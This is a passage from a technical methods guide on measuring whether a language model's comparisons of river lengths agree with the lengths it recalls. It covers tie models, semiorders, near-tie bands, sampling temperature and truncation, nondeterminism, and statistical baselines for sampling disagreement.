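where ν sets how common ties are. (*Paired comparisons with ties* gives this relation for a later version by Davidson and Beaver.) *The Rao-Kupper Model* (2023) recommends Davidson's version for its simpler expression for ties. The two also differ in what they imply about scoring. Suppose A has twice the strength of B, so that a judge who never declared a tie would choose A with probability 0.67.

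| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | A's share with half credit | A's share with ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper, θ = 1.5 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Davidson, ν = 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

If ties follow Davidson's model, dropping them recovers 0.67 exactly and half credit understates A's advantage. If they come from a threshold, half credit gets close to 0.67 and dropping them overstates A's advantage. The threshold account seems to fit a language model better when it answers "equal" because two lengths are close, which is a modest reason to prefer half credit for its choices as well as for its recalled lengths.

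Both models need many comparisons to fit. They give each river a single strength, so neither can reproduce circular preferences. In their basic forms, they also have no term for order of mention. If the experimenter records a tie whenever a choice changes with the order, a preference for the river named first will increase the estimated θ or ν, as if the language model could not tell the lengths apart.

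### Ties that do not carry over

Unlike exact equality, ties that come from a threshold are not transitive, so two rivers can each tie with a third without tying with each other. In *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), the psychologist Duncan Luce argued that people's indifference is not transitive, and worked out rules that such judgments should still obey. *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) quotes his example of someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. In the example, 401 cups range from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. The person cannot tell any cup from its neighbour, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

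Luce called this kind of ordering a semiorder. For a finite set of items, an ordering is a semiorder exactly when we can give each item a number *u* and find a fixed threshold δ such that

A beats B if and only if *u*(A) > *u*(B) + δ

With a threshold of 50 km, a 1,040 km river ties with both a 1,000 km river and a 1,080 km river, but the 1,080 km river counts as longer than the 1,000 km one. For rivers of very different lengths, a threshold of 5 percent makes more sense than one of 50 km. The percentage threshold amounts to a fixed threshold on the logarithm of length.

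A semiorder still rules out some patterns, so an experimenter can use it to look for real contradictions. If A beats B and B beats C, then A and C differ by more than two thresholds, so no fourth river can tie with all three. If A beats B and C beats D, then A must beat D or C must beat B. A model that breaks either rule cannot be comparing one fixed length per river with one fixed threshold.

Many reported inconsistencies are milder than this. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues had language models compare pairs of texts in both orders, and recorded a tie if the judge declared one or if its two verdicts differed. They counted an error when A tied with B and B tied with C but A did not tie with C. These contradictory ties account for most of the violations mentioned earlier.

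Their main remedy combines the probabilities from the two orders before picking a verdict, much like the averaging that Wang, Zhang and Choi tested. Suppose a judge prefers A by 0.60 to 0.30 when A comes first, and B by 0.55 to 0.35 when B comes first. The old rule records a tie because the verdicts conflict, while the new one adds the probabilities and picks A, by 0.95 to 0.85. For Llama-3.1-70B, the share of sets with at least one transitivity error fell from 15.22 to 4.40 percent for sets of five answers, and from 7.23 to 1.94 percent for sets of four. These rates depend on the size of the set, because five answers form ten triples and four answers form only four.

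The improvement is probably due largely to the judge declaring fewer ties, since fewer ties mean fewer chances for intransitive ones. Agreement with the human-checked verdicts rose only from 80.42 to 81.61 percent, and that measure counted a tie as wrong whenever the reference named a winner, so breaking ties at random would also have raised it.

Wang and colleagues also let the user set a tolerance, so that the judge declares a tie when two answers differ by no more than that amount. The default is zero, but they recommend a small positive value. A positive tolerance can create the intransitivity they count as an error. With a tolerance of 0.05, a judge that favours A over B by 0.04, B over C by 0.04 and A over C by 0.08 would record two ties and one win, even though it ranks the three answers consistently. An experimenter who applies a tolerance to river lengths should therefore expect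 intransitive ties and look for violations of the semiorder rules instead.

### Leaving out close pairs

A tolerance can also exclude close pairs from the score, but closeness is better defined by *r* than by kilometres. If the recalled lengths of two rivers are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 km and means 10 km apart, *r* is about 0.92. If the standard deviation is 300 km and the means are 200 km apart, *r* is only 0.68. A tolerance of 50 km would exclude the first pair and keep the second.

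The experimenter can keep near-ties and either weight each pair by its margin, |2*r* − 1|, or report agreement separately for several bands of *r*.

| Band of *r* | Pairs | Average margin | Choices that match the recalled order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 300 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.50 | 80% |
| 0.9 to 1 | 400 | 0.94 | 98% |

Counting every pair equally gives agreement of 78.2 percent. Excluding the closest band raises it to 90.3 percent, and weighting all pairs by margin gives 90.6 percent. None of these figures alone shows that the choices in the closest band were unrelated to the recalled order.

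There is a reasonable case for giving close pairs little weight. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) points out that under the Bradley–Terry model the two possible verdicts on a close pair are almost equally likely, so a reversal is weak evidence that the judge erred. The stronger item wins with probability 0.525 when the log strengths differ by 0.1, but with probability 0.953 when they differ by 3, which makes a reversal good evidence of an error. Brocai and Becker also simulated judges that all agreed with human choices 60 percent of the time and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. The judges whose errors fell mostly on distant pairs recovered the human ranking much less accurately.

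They then tested six language models as judges of 200 student essays and 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading. Each model saw every pair in both orders. The table gives four models' results on the school texts. "Consistency" is the share of pairs for which the model chose the same text in both orders, and the last column is the rank correlation between the model's ranking and the teachers'.

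| Judge | Consistency, all pairs | Closest quarter | Most distant quarter | Correlation with teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.825 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.676 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.830 |

Going by these figures, the closest quarter of pairs produced about 45 percent of Gemma-3-12B's reversals, and the most distant quarter about 4 percent. Gemma-3-4B gave contradictory answers on nearly four pairs in five, yet its ranking was not significantly worse than GPT-5.4-nano's. Across all twelve combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.897 with consistency on distant pairs, but only 0.245 with consistency on close pairs. Although there are only twelve data points and both datasets come from schools, the difference is large.

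None of the judges produced a pure cycle of preferences in either dataset. The most common transitivity failure was two ties followed by a win, which made up 3.6 to 29.3 percent of all triples. Brocai and Becker argue, in line with Luce, that such triples can be valid.

Their argument is about judges whose job is to produce a good ranking. Someone studying how a model compares rivers has a different reason to look at close pairs, because shortcuts affect those answers most. Suppose fame adds 1 to the log-odds of naming a river. If the recalled lengths alone would give a probability of 0.50, fame raises it to 0.73, but it raises a probability of 0.98 only to 0.993. Excluding near-ties therefore removes the pairs in which this shortcut is easiest to see. In the 1,000-pair example, the 50 percent in the closest band could come from a model that guesses or from one that always names the more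 famous river, provided fame is unrelated to the recalled order there. After exclusion, the two models would have identical scores.

The recorded reversals were far from random. When GPT-5.4-mini contradicted itself on the school texts, it chose whichever text came first in 97 percent of cases. On the essays, it did so in only 3 percent, nearly always choosing the second instead. Brocai and Becker describe such reversals as indecision about close pairs, which may be right, but the model still had a consistent preference for one position within each set of texts.

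### Setting the bands

Reporting agreement by band shows the results for close pairs without letting them dominate the total. The experimenter should fix the limits of the bands before seeing any agreement scores, because a tolerance chosen afterward can easily make a model look consistent. The experimenter should also use different draws to assign a pair to a band and to score it.

For example, suppose two rivers have identical recall distributions with few repeated lengths, so that *r* is 0.5, and the model names each river half the time. With 20 draws per river, the estimate of *r* will fall outside the range from 0.4 to 0.6 about 28 percent of the time. Estimates above 0.6 average about 0.65. If we used the same draws to assign pairs to bands and to score them, these pairs would enter a higher band with an apparent gap of −0.15, even though the model's choices match its recalled lengths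 perfectly. If we score them with new draws, the estimate averages 0.5 and the gap averages zero.

An experimenter with 100 draws per river can use 50 to choose the band and 50 to compute the score, then swap the halves and average the results. Each half should include every wording equally often. Grouping pairs by the difference in their true lengths, much as Brocai and Becker did with human ratings, also avoids the bias. But two rivers whose lengths differ by 500 km can still be a near-tie for a model that recalls both badly, so true differences are a poor substitute when the question is about the values the model recalls.

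### Errors near the boundary that are not noise

Some mismatches in the closest band may come from errors in the comparison itself rather than from chance. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The prompt contained both quantities, so the models had nothing to recall, and the researchers used greedy decoding, so the answers were not randomly sampled. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart but still fell sharply as they got closer.

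They measured closeness as the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the two quantities in the same unit, which is about −0.04 for 110 cm and 1.2 m. They fitted regressions to predict how strongly a model preferred one answer over the other, based on the two answers' log probabilities. The table gives the share of variance in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences that the regressions explained on new comparisons of metric lengths.

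| Inputs to the regression | All comparisons | Difference of 0.2 or less |
|---|---|---|
| True difference between the quantities | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

A difference of 0.2 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.6, so many of these "close" pairs were not very close. Within that range, the true difference explained almost none of the model's preference, but two crude cues explained about three quarters of it. When two quantities this close have different metric units, the cues must point in opposite directions, as they do for 110 cm and 1.2 m. The cues largely predicted the model's errors there.

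Sasaki and colleagues also replaced the parts of the model's internal activations that tracked these two cues with values from other prompts. The model's answers then changed as predicted more often than when they replaced the parts that tracked the two quantities on a common scale. They note that their methods do not identify a unique mechanism, and the unit cue has no counterpart when both river lengths are in kilometres. But the experiment shows that a model can be unreliable on close pairs and still make errors that follow a regular pattern.

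A simple first check for rivers is to average, over the pairs in the closest band, the probability that the model names the more famous river. If the recalled lengths in that band do not favour famous rivers and the mismatches are only noise, the average should be close to 0.5. An average of, say, 0.70 would mean that fame, or something associated with it, is influencing the choices.

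## Choosing the temperature and other sampling settings

Each value of *r* and *c* applies only to the temperature at which the experimenter measured it. Changing the temperature usually alters the two by different amounts, so a model's choices can match its recalled lengths at one temperature and contradict them at another.

### How temperature changes lengths and choices

Dividing every token's score by *T* before softmax, as in the formula given earlier, has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A token with probability *p*ᵢ at temperature 1 therefore has this probability at temperature *T*:

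*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between two tokens, so odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4. The decoder applies temperature to one token at a time, not to a whole river length or to the probability that one river is longer.

Take again the model that recalls 700 km (60%) or 1,000 km (40%) for river A, and 800 km (60%) or 650 km (40%) for river B. Suppose its choices match these lengths exactly at temperature 1, so that *r* = *c* = 0.64. Suppose also that each answer depends on a single uncertain token, which is the first digit for a length and the river's name for a comparison. Halving the temperature has these effects:

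- The probability of 700 km for A rises from 0.60 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69, and so does that of 800 km for B.
- B is longer only when the model gives 700 km and 800 km, which now has probability 0.69 × 0.69 = 0.48, so *r* falls to 0.52.
- The choice probability *c* rises to 0.64² / (0.64² + 0.36²) = 0.76.

| Temperature | *r* | *c* | Gap | Draw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.57 | −0.13 | 53% |
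| 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.76 | +0.24 | 51% |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.95 | +0.73 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the model more likely to recall 700 km for river A and 800 km for river B, the only combination in which B is longer. It also makes the model more likely to choose A as the longer river, because A was already the likelier answer. At temperature zero, the model recalls these lengths but names A as longer, so it contradicts itself every time. Yet its choices matched its lengths perfectly at temperature 1, and it used no shortcut.

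This reversal happens only when the greedy lengths give the opposite order to *r*. In the earlier Elbe and Vistula example, the Elbe is longer by both measures. If *c* and *r* are both 0.76 at temperature 1, halving the temperature raises *r* to 0.85 and *c* to 0.91, and at temperature zero both are 1.

Using different temperatures for the two questions by itself creates a gap between *r* and *c*. If an experimenter samples the lengths at temperature 1 but takes the greedy answer to the comparison, the model in the example has *r* = 0.64 and *c* = 1, and the gap of 0.36 is entirely due to the settings.

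### What this means for greedy-only studies

Lehmann and colleagues used greedy decoding for both the lengths and the choices, so some of the mismatches they recorded could have arisen this way, but their data cannot show how many. The effect is unlikely to explain their strongest shortcut, the order of the names, because the recalled lengths come from separate prompts and stay the same whichever river the comparison mentions first. Sampling at temperature 1 for a few hundred of the same pairs would show how often the greedy lengths and *r* point to different rivers.

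A single sampled answer may be one that the model rarely gives. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) describes this problem in an experiment that sampled car recommendations at a temperature of 0.7 and then had the model compare each one with a reference car. A follow-up used one recommendation at temperature zero for each of 150 requests. GPT-5.4's recommendation differed from the reference in 132 usable cases, and in seven of these (5.3 percent) the model preferred the reference car in both presentation orders. Some disagreement therefore remained without deliberate sampling. The study does not attribute the change in the rate to temperature alone, because the recommended cars and the collection dates also differed.

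### Why the greedy number may not be the most probable one

Temperature can have surprising effects on numbers that take several tokens. In the earlier example, the most probable length is 980 km, but greedy decoding misses it because it picks the most probable first token. That token is "1", whose probability of 0.55 is split over five equally likely lengths, while "9" has a probability of 0.45.

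Lowering the temperature makes this gradually worse. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of starting with "9" falls to 0.40, and the probability of 980 km falls with it. Applying the formula to whole lengths instead would have raised the probability of 980 km to 0.77. A low temperature does not reliably concentrate samples on the model's most probable length.

The uncertain token may also come late in the number. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) describes a case where a model's leading answers, 15 and 17, were nearly tied. Both start with the token "1", so the choice between them comes at the second digit. The lengths 1,094 and 1,047 differ only after "1,0", so someone who checked only the first digit's probability could miss the uncertainty about the length.

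It is unclear how often greedy decoding misses the most probable answer in practice. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for this on one train puzzle and found that each model's greedy answer was more probable than the correct solution. This is only weak evidence that greedy decoding found the most probable answer, because another answer could have been more probable than both. For river lengths, an experimenter can check by comparing the greedy length with the most frequent length among 100 samples at temperature 1.

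### What truncation removes

Many services also limit which tokens the decoder can pick. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches *p*, and discards the rest. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives the example of three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a top-p of 0.5, the decoder can pick either of the first two but not the third. Rescaled to sum to 1, their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4.

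Truncation can turn a strong preference into a certainty. If a model names the Elbe with probability 0.96 and the Vistula with probability 0.04, a top-p of 0.95 removes the Vistula and raises *c* to 1. If the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06, both names stay and *c* doesn't change. In the example of rivers A and B, a top-p of 0.5 would leave only the likelier token for each answer at any temperature, and so produce the same contradiction as greedy decoding.

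The effect of top-p on lengths depends on the token at which they diverge. Suppose 4 percent of a model's answers start with "9", and 96 percent start with "1" and continue with one of 40 equally likely endings. A top-p of 0.95 removes every length that starts with "9" but keeps 38 of the 40 endings, even though each of those lengths had a probability of only 2.4 percent. Top-p can therefore remove a length that is more likely than some of the lengths it keeps.

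The effect of top-k also depends on the tokenizer. If the tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, a top-k of 20 keeps all ten digits, as long as no other tokens rank above them. If three digits form one token, there are up to a thousand candidates for one position, and the same setting can discard most of the spread. Two models with the same top-k may therefore lose very different amounts of their recall distributions.

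When software applies the temperature before top-p, the two effects combine. A temperature of 0.5 raises a choice's probability from 0.85 to 0.97, and a top-p of 0.95 then makes that choice certain. Recommended settings often include both, so an experimenter who wants the whole distribution has to turn truncation off explicitly. Gu and colleagues, for example, used the recommended temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20 for the Qwen3 models.

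A service may also not apply the sampling settings as requested. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, on one cloud service, took the same sequence of actions in more than 99 percent of runs at a temperature of 0.7, because the service did not fully apply the temperature unless top-p was below 1. With top-p at 0.95, the model averaged 3.2 different sequences per question. On such a service, setting top-p to 1 to turn off truncation could make a recall distribution look far too narrow. Sampling a value for an obscure river 50 times at each of two temperatures would show whether the spread changes.

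### Temperature zero is not always repeatable

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it should give the same one every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to the batch-dependent rounding described earlier, which varies because the batch size changes with server load.

Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 continued with "Queens" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City". With batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. A reply that contains only a length is much shorter, so it has fewer opportunities to diverge.

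*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* measures a per-token rate for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, by comparing texts processed alone with the same texts processed in a batch of 32.

- In float16, a 16-bit number format, the most probable token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19 percent. In every case the top two scores differed by less than 0.05, which with only two candidates means probabilities of about 0.51 and 0.49.
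- In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, it changed at 320 steps, or about 1 percent. At roughly one step in a thousand, the difference between the top two scores shifted by 0.375 or more, which is enough to reverse probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41.
- In float32, a 32-bit format that needs about twice the memory and computation, it never changed.

The score differences for rivers A and B are about 0.41 for the lengths and 0.58 for the choice, so rounding errors of this size would rarely change the greedy answers, but they could easily change the choice on a pair where *c* is 0.52. A repeatability check should also use the real prompts, because in bfloat16 the batch size affected more than half of the steps in texts of 256 tokens but none in texts of 512.

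Users of commercial services see more variation, and it has more causes. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent 70 prompts to seven commercial models, each through two services. The models had to decide whether a document satisfied a requirement and explain why. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts got different answers when the same request was sent five times in one day.

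| Model and service | Temperature 0 | Verdict changed | Any text changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | Accepted | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | Accepted | 4 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | Ignored | 0 | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | Rejected | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | Rejected | 11 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI API | Rejected | 14 | 70 |

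Only the two Claude Haiku 4.5 rows measure repeatability at temperature zero. The model was much more repeatable through one service than through the other, so a report should name the service as well as the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave stable verdicts within each day but changed one between the two days of the test, so an experimenter should mix recall and comparison prompts in the same session instead of running them on different days.

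Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic system, but the results of his test on his own server agree with Thinking Machines Lab's. When he ran eight streams of requests at once with batch-invariant routines off, Gemma 4 31B's text changed on 58 of the 70 prompts and its verdict changed on five. With the routines on, no text or verdict changed, and the run took 18 percent longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode in an open-source server.

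Repeated requests measure repeatability only if they are identical, because low repeatability does not always come from the hardware. Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, asked models which of two options was closer in meaning to an Italian word or an invented one. At temperature zero, three models behind commercial interfaces gave the same answer in all three runs on only 32 to 60 percent of items. A model on the researchers' own computer did so on only 49 to 58 percent, even with greedy decoding, which should have been close to fully repeatable. The researchers reshuffled the list of questions before each run, so something other than server load may have changed between runs.

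Fixing the random seed does not reliably make a hosted model's outputs repeatable. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026), researchers resent four calls to a hosted model at temperature 1 with the same seed, and none reproduced the original output. A server they controlled reproduced all 34. Four calls is a very small sample, and the hosted service may have ignored the seed.

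A few identical answers are also weak evidence that the model's answer is stable. Suzuki points out that after five matching runs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the chance that a run gives a different answer is still 45 percent. Twenty matching runs lower that limit to 14 percent.

### Models that reason before answering

A growing number of reasoning models do not let the user choose a temperature. Eight of the 14 combinations of model and service in Suzuki's test rejected a temperature of zero. Another four, all from Google, accepted the setting but ignore it, according to Google's documentation. In these cases, the experimenter can only use the provider's default for both questions and report that the temperature is unknown or fixed.

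Hidden reasoning adds variation that the final answer's token probabilities do not show. If a model reasons its way to 700 km for river A in 60 percent of runs and to 1,000 km in the rest, then by the time it writes its answer, the number it reached in that run has a probability close to 1. When the reasoning cannot be switched off, the experimenter has to repeat it along with the answer, perhaps 100 times per river, to measure this variation.

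The temperature formula cannot predict how *r* and *c* change in such models, because temperature affects every token of the reasoning. A different early token can lead the model to recall other lengths or use another method.

Reducing reasoning does not necessarily make answers steadier. Suzuki repeated the test with the lowest reasoning setting on the eight combinations that allowed it, and the number of prompts with changed verdicts rose in seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna through the OpenAI API, it rose from 14 to 42 of 70. His prompts contained long documents, so the results may differ for short questions about rivers. Measuring with reasoning on and off as separate conditions is still safer, as is using the same reasoning level within each condition when asking for lengths and for choices.

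### A default setting

A reasonable default is temperature 1 without truncation for both questions. The decoder then samples from the probabilities that the model computes, so samples and token probabilities estimate the same distribution. *D-Models and E-Models* used temperature 1 for this reason. This setting does not necessarily show what a model believes, because the later stages of training can make its probabilities more extreme. But any other temperature adds a distortion that affects lengths and choices differently.

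Sampling without truncation lets in absurd answers, but these distort *r* less than they would a mean, since a stray length of 10,940 km counts only as one draw in which that river is longer. If malformed replies become common, it may be worth using a mild top-p such as 0.99 for both questions and reporting the change.

Repeating the measurement at a few other temperatures, such as 0.5, 0.7 and 1.3, shows whether the result depends on the setting. With an open model, the experimenter can save the token scores for each branch and recalculate the probabilities at every temperature without drawing new samples. There is little reason to go much higher, because when Gu and colleagues raised the temperature as high as 10, models often failed to follow the answer format and gave extreme values more often.

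If *c* stays above *r* at all these temperatures, the temperature setting probably doesn't explain the gap. If the gap appears only at low temperatures, as it does for rivers A and B, sharpening could explain it. Researchers should fix the main temperature in advance, because picking the one with the smallest gap would make almost any model look consistent.

All the runs should use the same version of the model and ideally take place within a few days of each other. The physics study *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) used a temperature of 0.7 and later repeated its tests at 1.0, the default that Google recommends for Gemini 3. By then Google had withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro, so the researchers had to use its successor. The gap in performance between the Flash and Pro models narrowed, but the comparison cannot show how much of that came from the temperature.

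The report should list greedy results separately, along with the share of answers that changed when the experimenter repeated identical requests. Greedy results allow comparison with earlier work and show what a user of greedy decoding would see. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) did the reverse, using greedy answers as its main result and temperature 1 as a check. Its reasoning was that greedy decoding works with any model but does not show the range of the model's responses.

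### Measuring at the deployed setting

Temperature 1 is the wrong choice for estimating how often users of a particular product will see a contradiction. A company that runs its assistant at 0.2 needs measurements at 0.2, with the same truncation, instructions and reasoning level. For rivers A and B, the chance that one choice matches one pair of recalled lengths is 54 percent at temperature 1 but only 25 percent at 0.2, so a test at temperature 1 would badly underestimate the number of contradictions. Many people lower the temperature to make a model more consistent, but for this pair that would make its choices match its recalled lengths less often.

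Consumer chat products usually hide these settings, but an experimenter can still measure how much the answers vary by asking the same questions repeatedly. *Ask Again* (2026) did this with ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that at most 0.062 percent of pairs of answers to the same question had identical text. Two answers can give the same value in different words, so a recall study should compare the extracted numbers. The provider can also change the model or the settings during the study, so the experimenter should record the date and any model label with each answer. *Ask Again* had 1,200 groups of answers across the three products, each group containing repeated answers to one question, and the label changed within 97 Gemini groups and four ChatGPT groups.

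## Working out how much disagreement sampling alone produces

An experimenter needs to know how much disagreement sampling alone produces before treating disagreement as evidence of a shortcut. For rivers A and B at temperature 1, a model with *c* = *r* = 0.64 contradicts a sampled pair of lengths 46.1 percent of the time, even though its choices match its recall distributions exactly.

### Four baselines

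Four baselines are useful, and each is harder to beat than the one above it.

| Baseline | How to get it | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Calculate the agreement of unrelated answers | Agreement that arises only because both kinds of answer favour the same label |
| Rerun agreement | Ask each question again | Disagreement that arises because answers vary between runs |
| Simulated recall-then-compare | Replace the model's choices with comparisons of sampled lengths | Disagreement that a model comparing independent draws would also show |
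| Paraphrase baseline | Reword each kind of question | Disagreement that any change of wording would cause |

Chance agreement is 50 percent when the experimenter assigns the labels A and B at random. It is higher if the choices and the recalled lengths both usually favour A, for example because A is always the more famous river. In the earlier example of a model that chose by fame, independent errors similarly gave 59 percent agreement. Agreement above chance shows only that the choices are related to the recalled lengths.

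Rerun agreement is the probability that two independent samples from the same prompt give the same answer. If a model often changes its choice when asked again, its choices can't always agree with the lengths it recalls, whatever causes those choices.

To simulate recall-then-compare, the experimenter draws one collected length for each river, picks the river with the larger length, and scores this simulated choice the same way as a real one. Repeating this a thousand times gives the expected score and its spread. The simulation can use the real scoring code, so it also covers ties, refusals and unequal numbers of draws. The simulated choice and the recalled order must use different draws, or they would always match.

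The paraphrase baseline matters because a comparison question is worded differently from a question about one river's length. Some of the disagreement between their answers may come from the wording alone, as it could with two wordings of the same question.

### The rerun identity

Rerun agreement has a simple relationship to the gap between *c* and *r*. Take one pair of rivers with no ties and independent samples. Let *R* be the probability that two sampled recalled orders agree, *C* the probability that two sampled choices agree, and *D* the draw agreement between a choice and a recalled order:

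*R* = *r*² + (1 − *r*)²

*C* = *c*² + (1 − *c*)²

*D* = *rc* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)

Now subtract *D* from the average of *R* and *C*. The terms for answers that favour A leave (*r*² + *c*² − 2*rc*)/2, which is half of (*c* − *r*)². The terms for answers that favour B leave the same amount, because 1 − *r* and 1 − *c* are equally far apart. Hence

(*R* + *C*)/2 − *D* = (*c* − *r*)²

With *r* = 0.64 and *c* = 0.90, the calculation is:

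- *R* = 0.4096 + 0.1296 = 0.539
- *C* = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.820
- *D* = 0.576 + 0.036 = 0.612
- (0.5392 + 0.8200)/2 − 0.6120 = 0.0676, which is 0.26².

The model's choice and the order of its recalled values disagree about 39 percent of the time. Two samples of the same kind of answer disagree 32 percent of the time, averaged over the two kinds, so only about 7 percentage points come from the difference between the two kinds of answer.

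The calculation requires repeating both the length questions and the comparison question. If the model always names A, *D* is 0.64 and *R* is 0.539. Someone who repeated only the length questions would conclude that the choices match the recalled orders better than the recalled orders match each other, and would miss a gap of 0.36. *C* is 1 here, so the average of *R* and *C* is 0.770. Subtracting *D* leaves 0.130, the square of the 0.36 gap.

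Pooling recalled orders with choices is also a mistake. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) compares two ways to calculate chance agreement between two sets of yes or no answers. One uses the overall share of "yes" answers and the other uses each set's own share. The results differ by half the squared difference between the two sets' shares. In the example, pooling gives A a share of 0.77 and an expected agreement of 0.646. That is only 0.034 above *D*, so pooling has removed half of the squared gap.

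### Estimating the squared gap

Rerun agreement must come from distinct draws. An answer always agrees with itself, so including those comparisons makes a model look steadier than it is. With ten choices and a true *c* of 0.5, it would raise the average estimate of *C* from 50 to 55 percent. If *m* of *k* choices name A, the correct estimate is

estimated *C* = [*m*(*m* − 1) + (*k* − *m*)(*k* − *m* − 1)] / [*k*(*k* − 1)]

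Recalled orders need more care because each one compares two drawn lengths, one for river A and one for river B. Two orders are independent only if they share neither length. Orders that share the length drawn for A agree 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 53.9 percent for orders that share neither length.

Splitting the data is easier. The experimenter randomly divides the lengths for each river and the choices for each pair into two halves, calculates the gap *c* − *r* in each half and multiplies the two results. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the product equals the squared true gap on average. If the halves give gaps of 0.31 and 0.22, the estimate is 0.068. Some products will be negative when the true gap is small. They should stay in the average, because replacing them with zero would bias it upwards.

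An estimate for one pair is usually too noisy to interpret. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* gives a worst-case bound for a related measure, the share of runs that produce the most common answer. With 95 percent confidence, the estimated share is within 43 percentage points of the true one after ten runs, and within 30 points after 20. Actual errors are usually much smaller. The measure is also biased upward in small samples. In ten tosses of a fair coin, for example, the more common side comes up 62 percent of the time on average. Agreement between distinct runs does not have this bias.

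The squared gap has to be calculated for each pair before averaging over pairs. Suppose one pair has *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.6, and another has *r* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.9. Both averages are 0.75, so comparing them suggests a perfect match, although each pair has a squared gap of 0.09. Averaging *R*, *C* and *D* over the pairs and then applying the identity also gives the correct result, 0.67 − 0.58 = 0.09. The squared gap also has to be calculated separately for each order of the names, because averaging *c* over the orders first would cancel the gaps of +0.20 and −0.20 in the earlier example.

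### An audit of 100 pairs

Suppose an experimenter audits 100 pairs of rivers, taking one choice and one fresh pair of lengths for each. From earlier sampling, 60 of the pairs have *r* = 0.98 and the other 40 have *r* = 0.60. If the model's choices match its recalled lengths exactly, so that *c* = *r* for every pair, the expected draw agreement is:

- 0.98² + 0.02² = 96.1 percent on the 60 clear pairs
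- 0.60² + 0.40² = 52.0 percent on the 40 close pairs
- 0.6 × 96.1 + 0.4 × 52.0 = 78.4 percent overall.

More than one audited choice in five should therefore contradict the lengths. The variance of a single match is 0.961 × 0.039 = 0.038 on a clear pair and 0.52 × 0.48 = 0.250 on a close one. These sum to 12.2 over the 100 pairs, so the number of matches has a standard deviation of 3.5 and the percentage has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the audit finds 78 percent agreement, sampling alone can account for the disagreement. A result of 70 percent is about 2.4 standard errors too low, and a deviation at least that large in either direction would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

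The expected figure depends on how consistency is scored. Lehmann and colleagues compared choices with one stored value per entity, which stays the same across comparisons. If the stored values give the likelier order for every pair, a model that draws lengths and compares them would have an internal consistency of 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 60 = 82.8 percent. A result of 83 percent would therefore not show that the model used a shortcut in the other 17 percent of comparisons.

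However, a model can score about 78 percent even when *c* differs from *r*. Consider a model that always names the likelier river on the clear pairs and the more famous river on the close ones. If the more famous river is also the likelier one in half of the close pairs, draw agreement is 0.6 × 98 + 0.4 × 50 = 78.8 percent. This model uses fame for 40 percent of its decisions and still passes the audit, because its consistent answers on the clear pairs offset the mismatches on the close ones.

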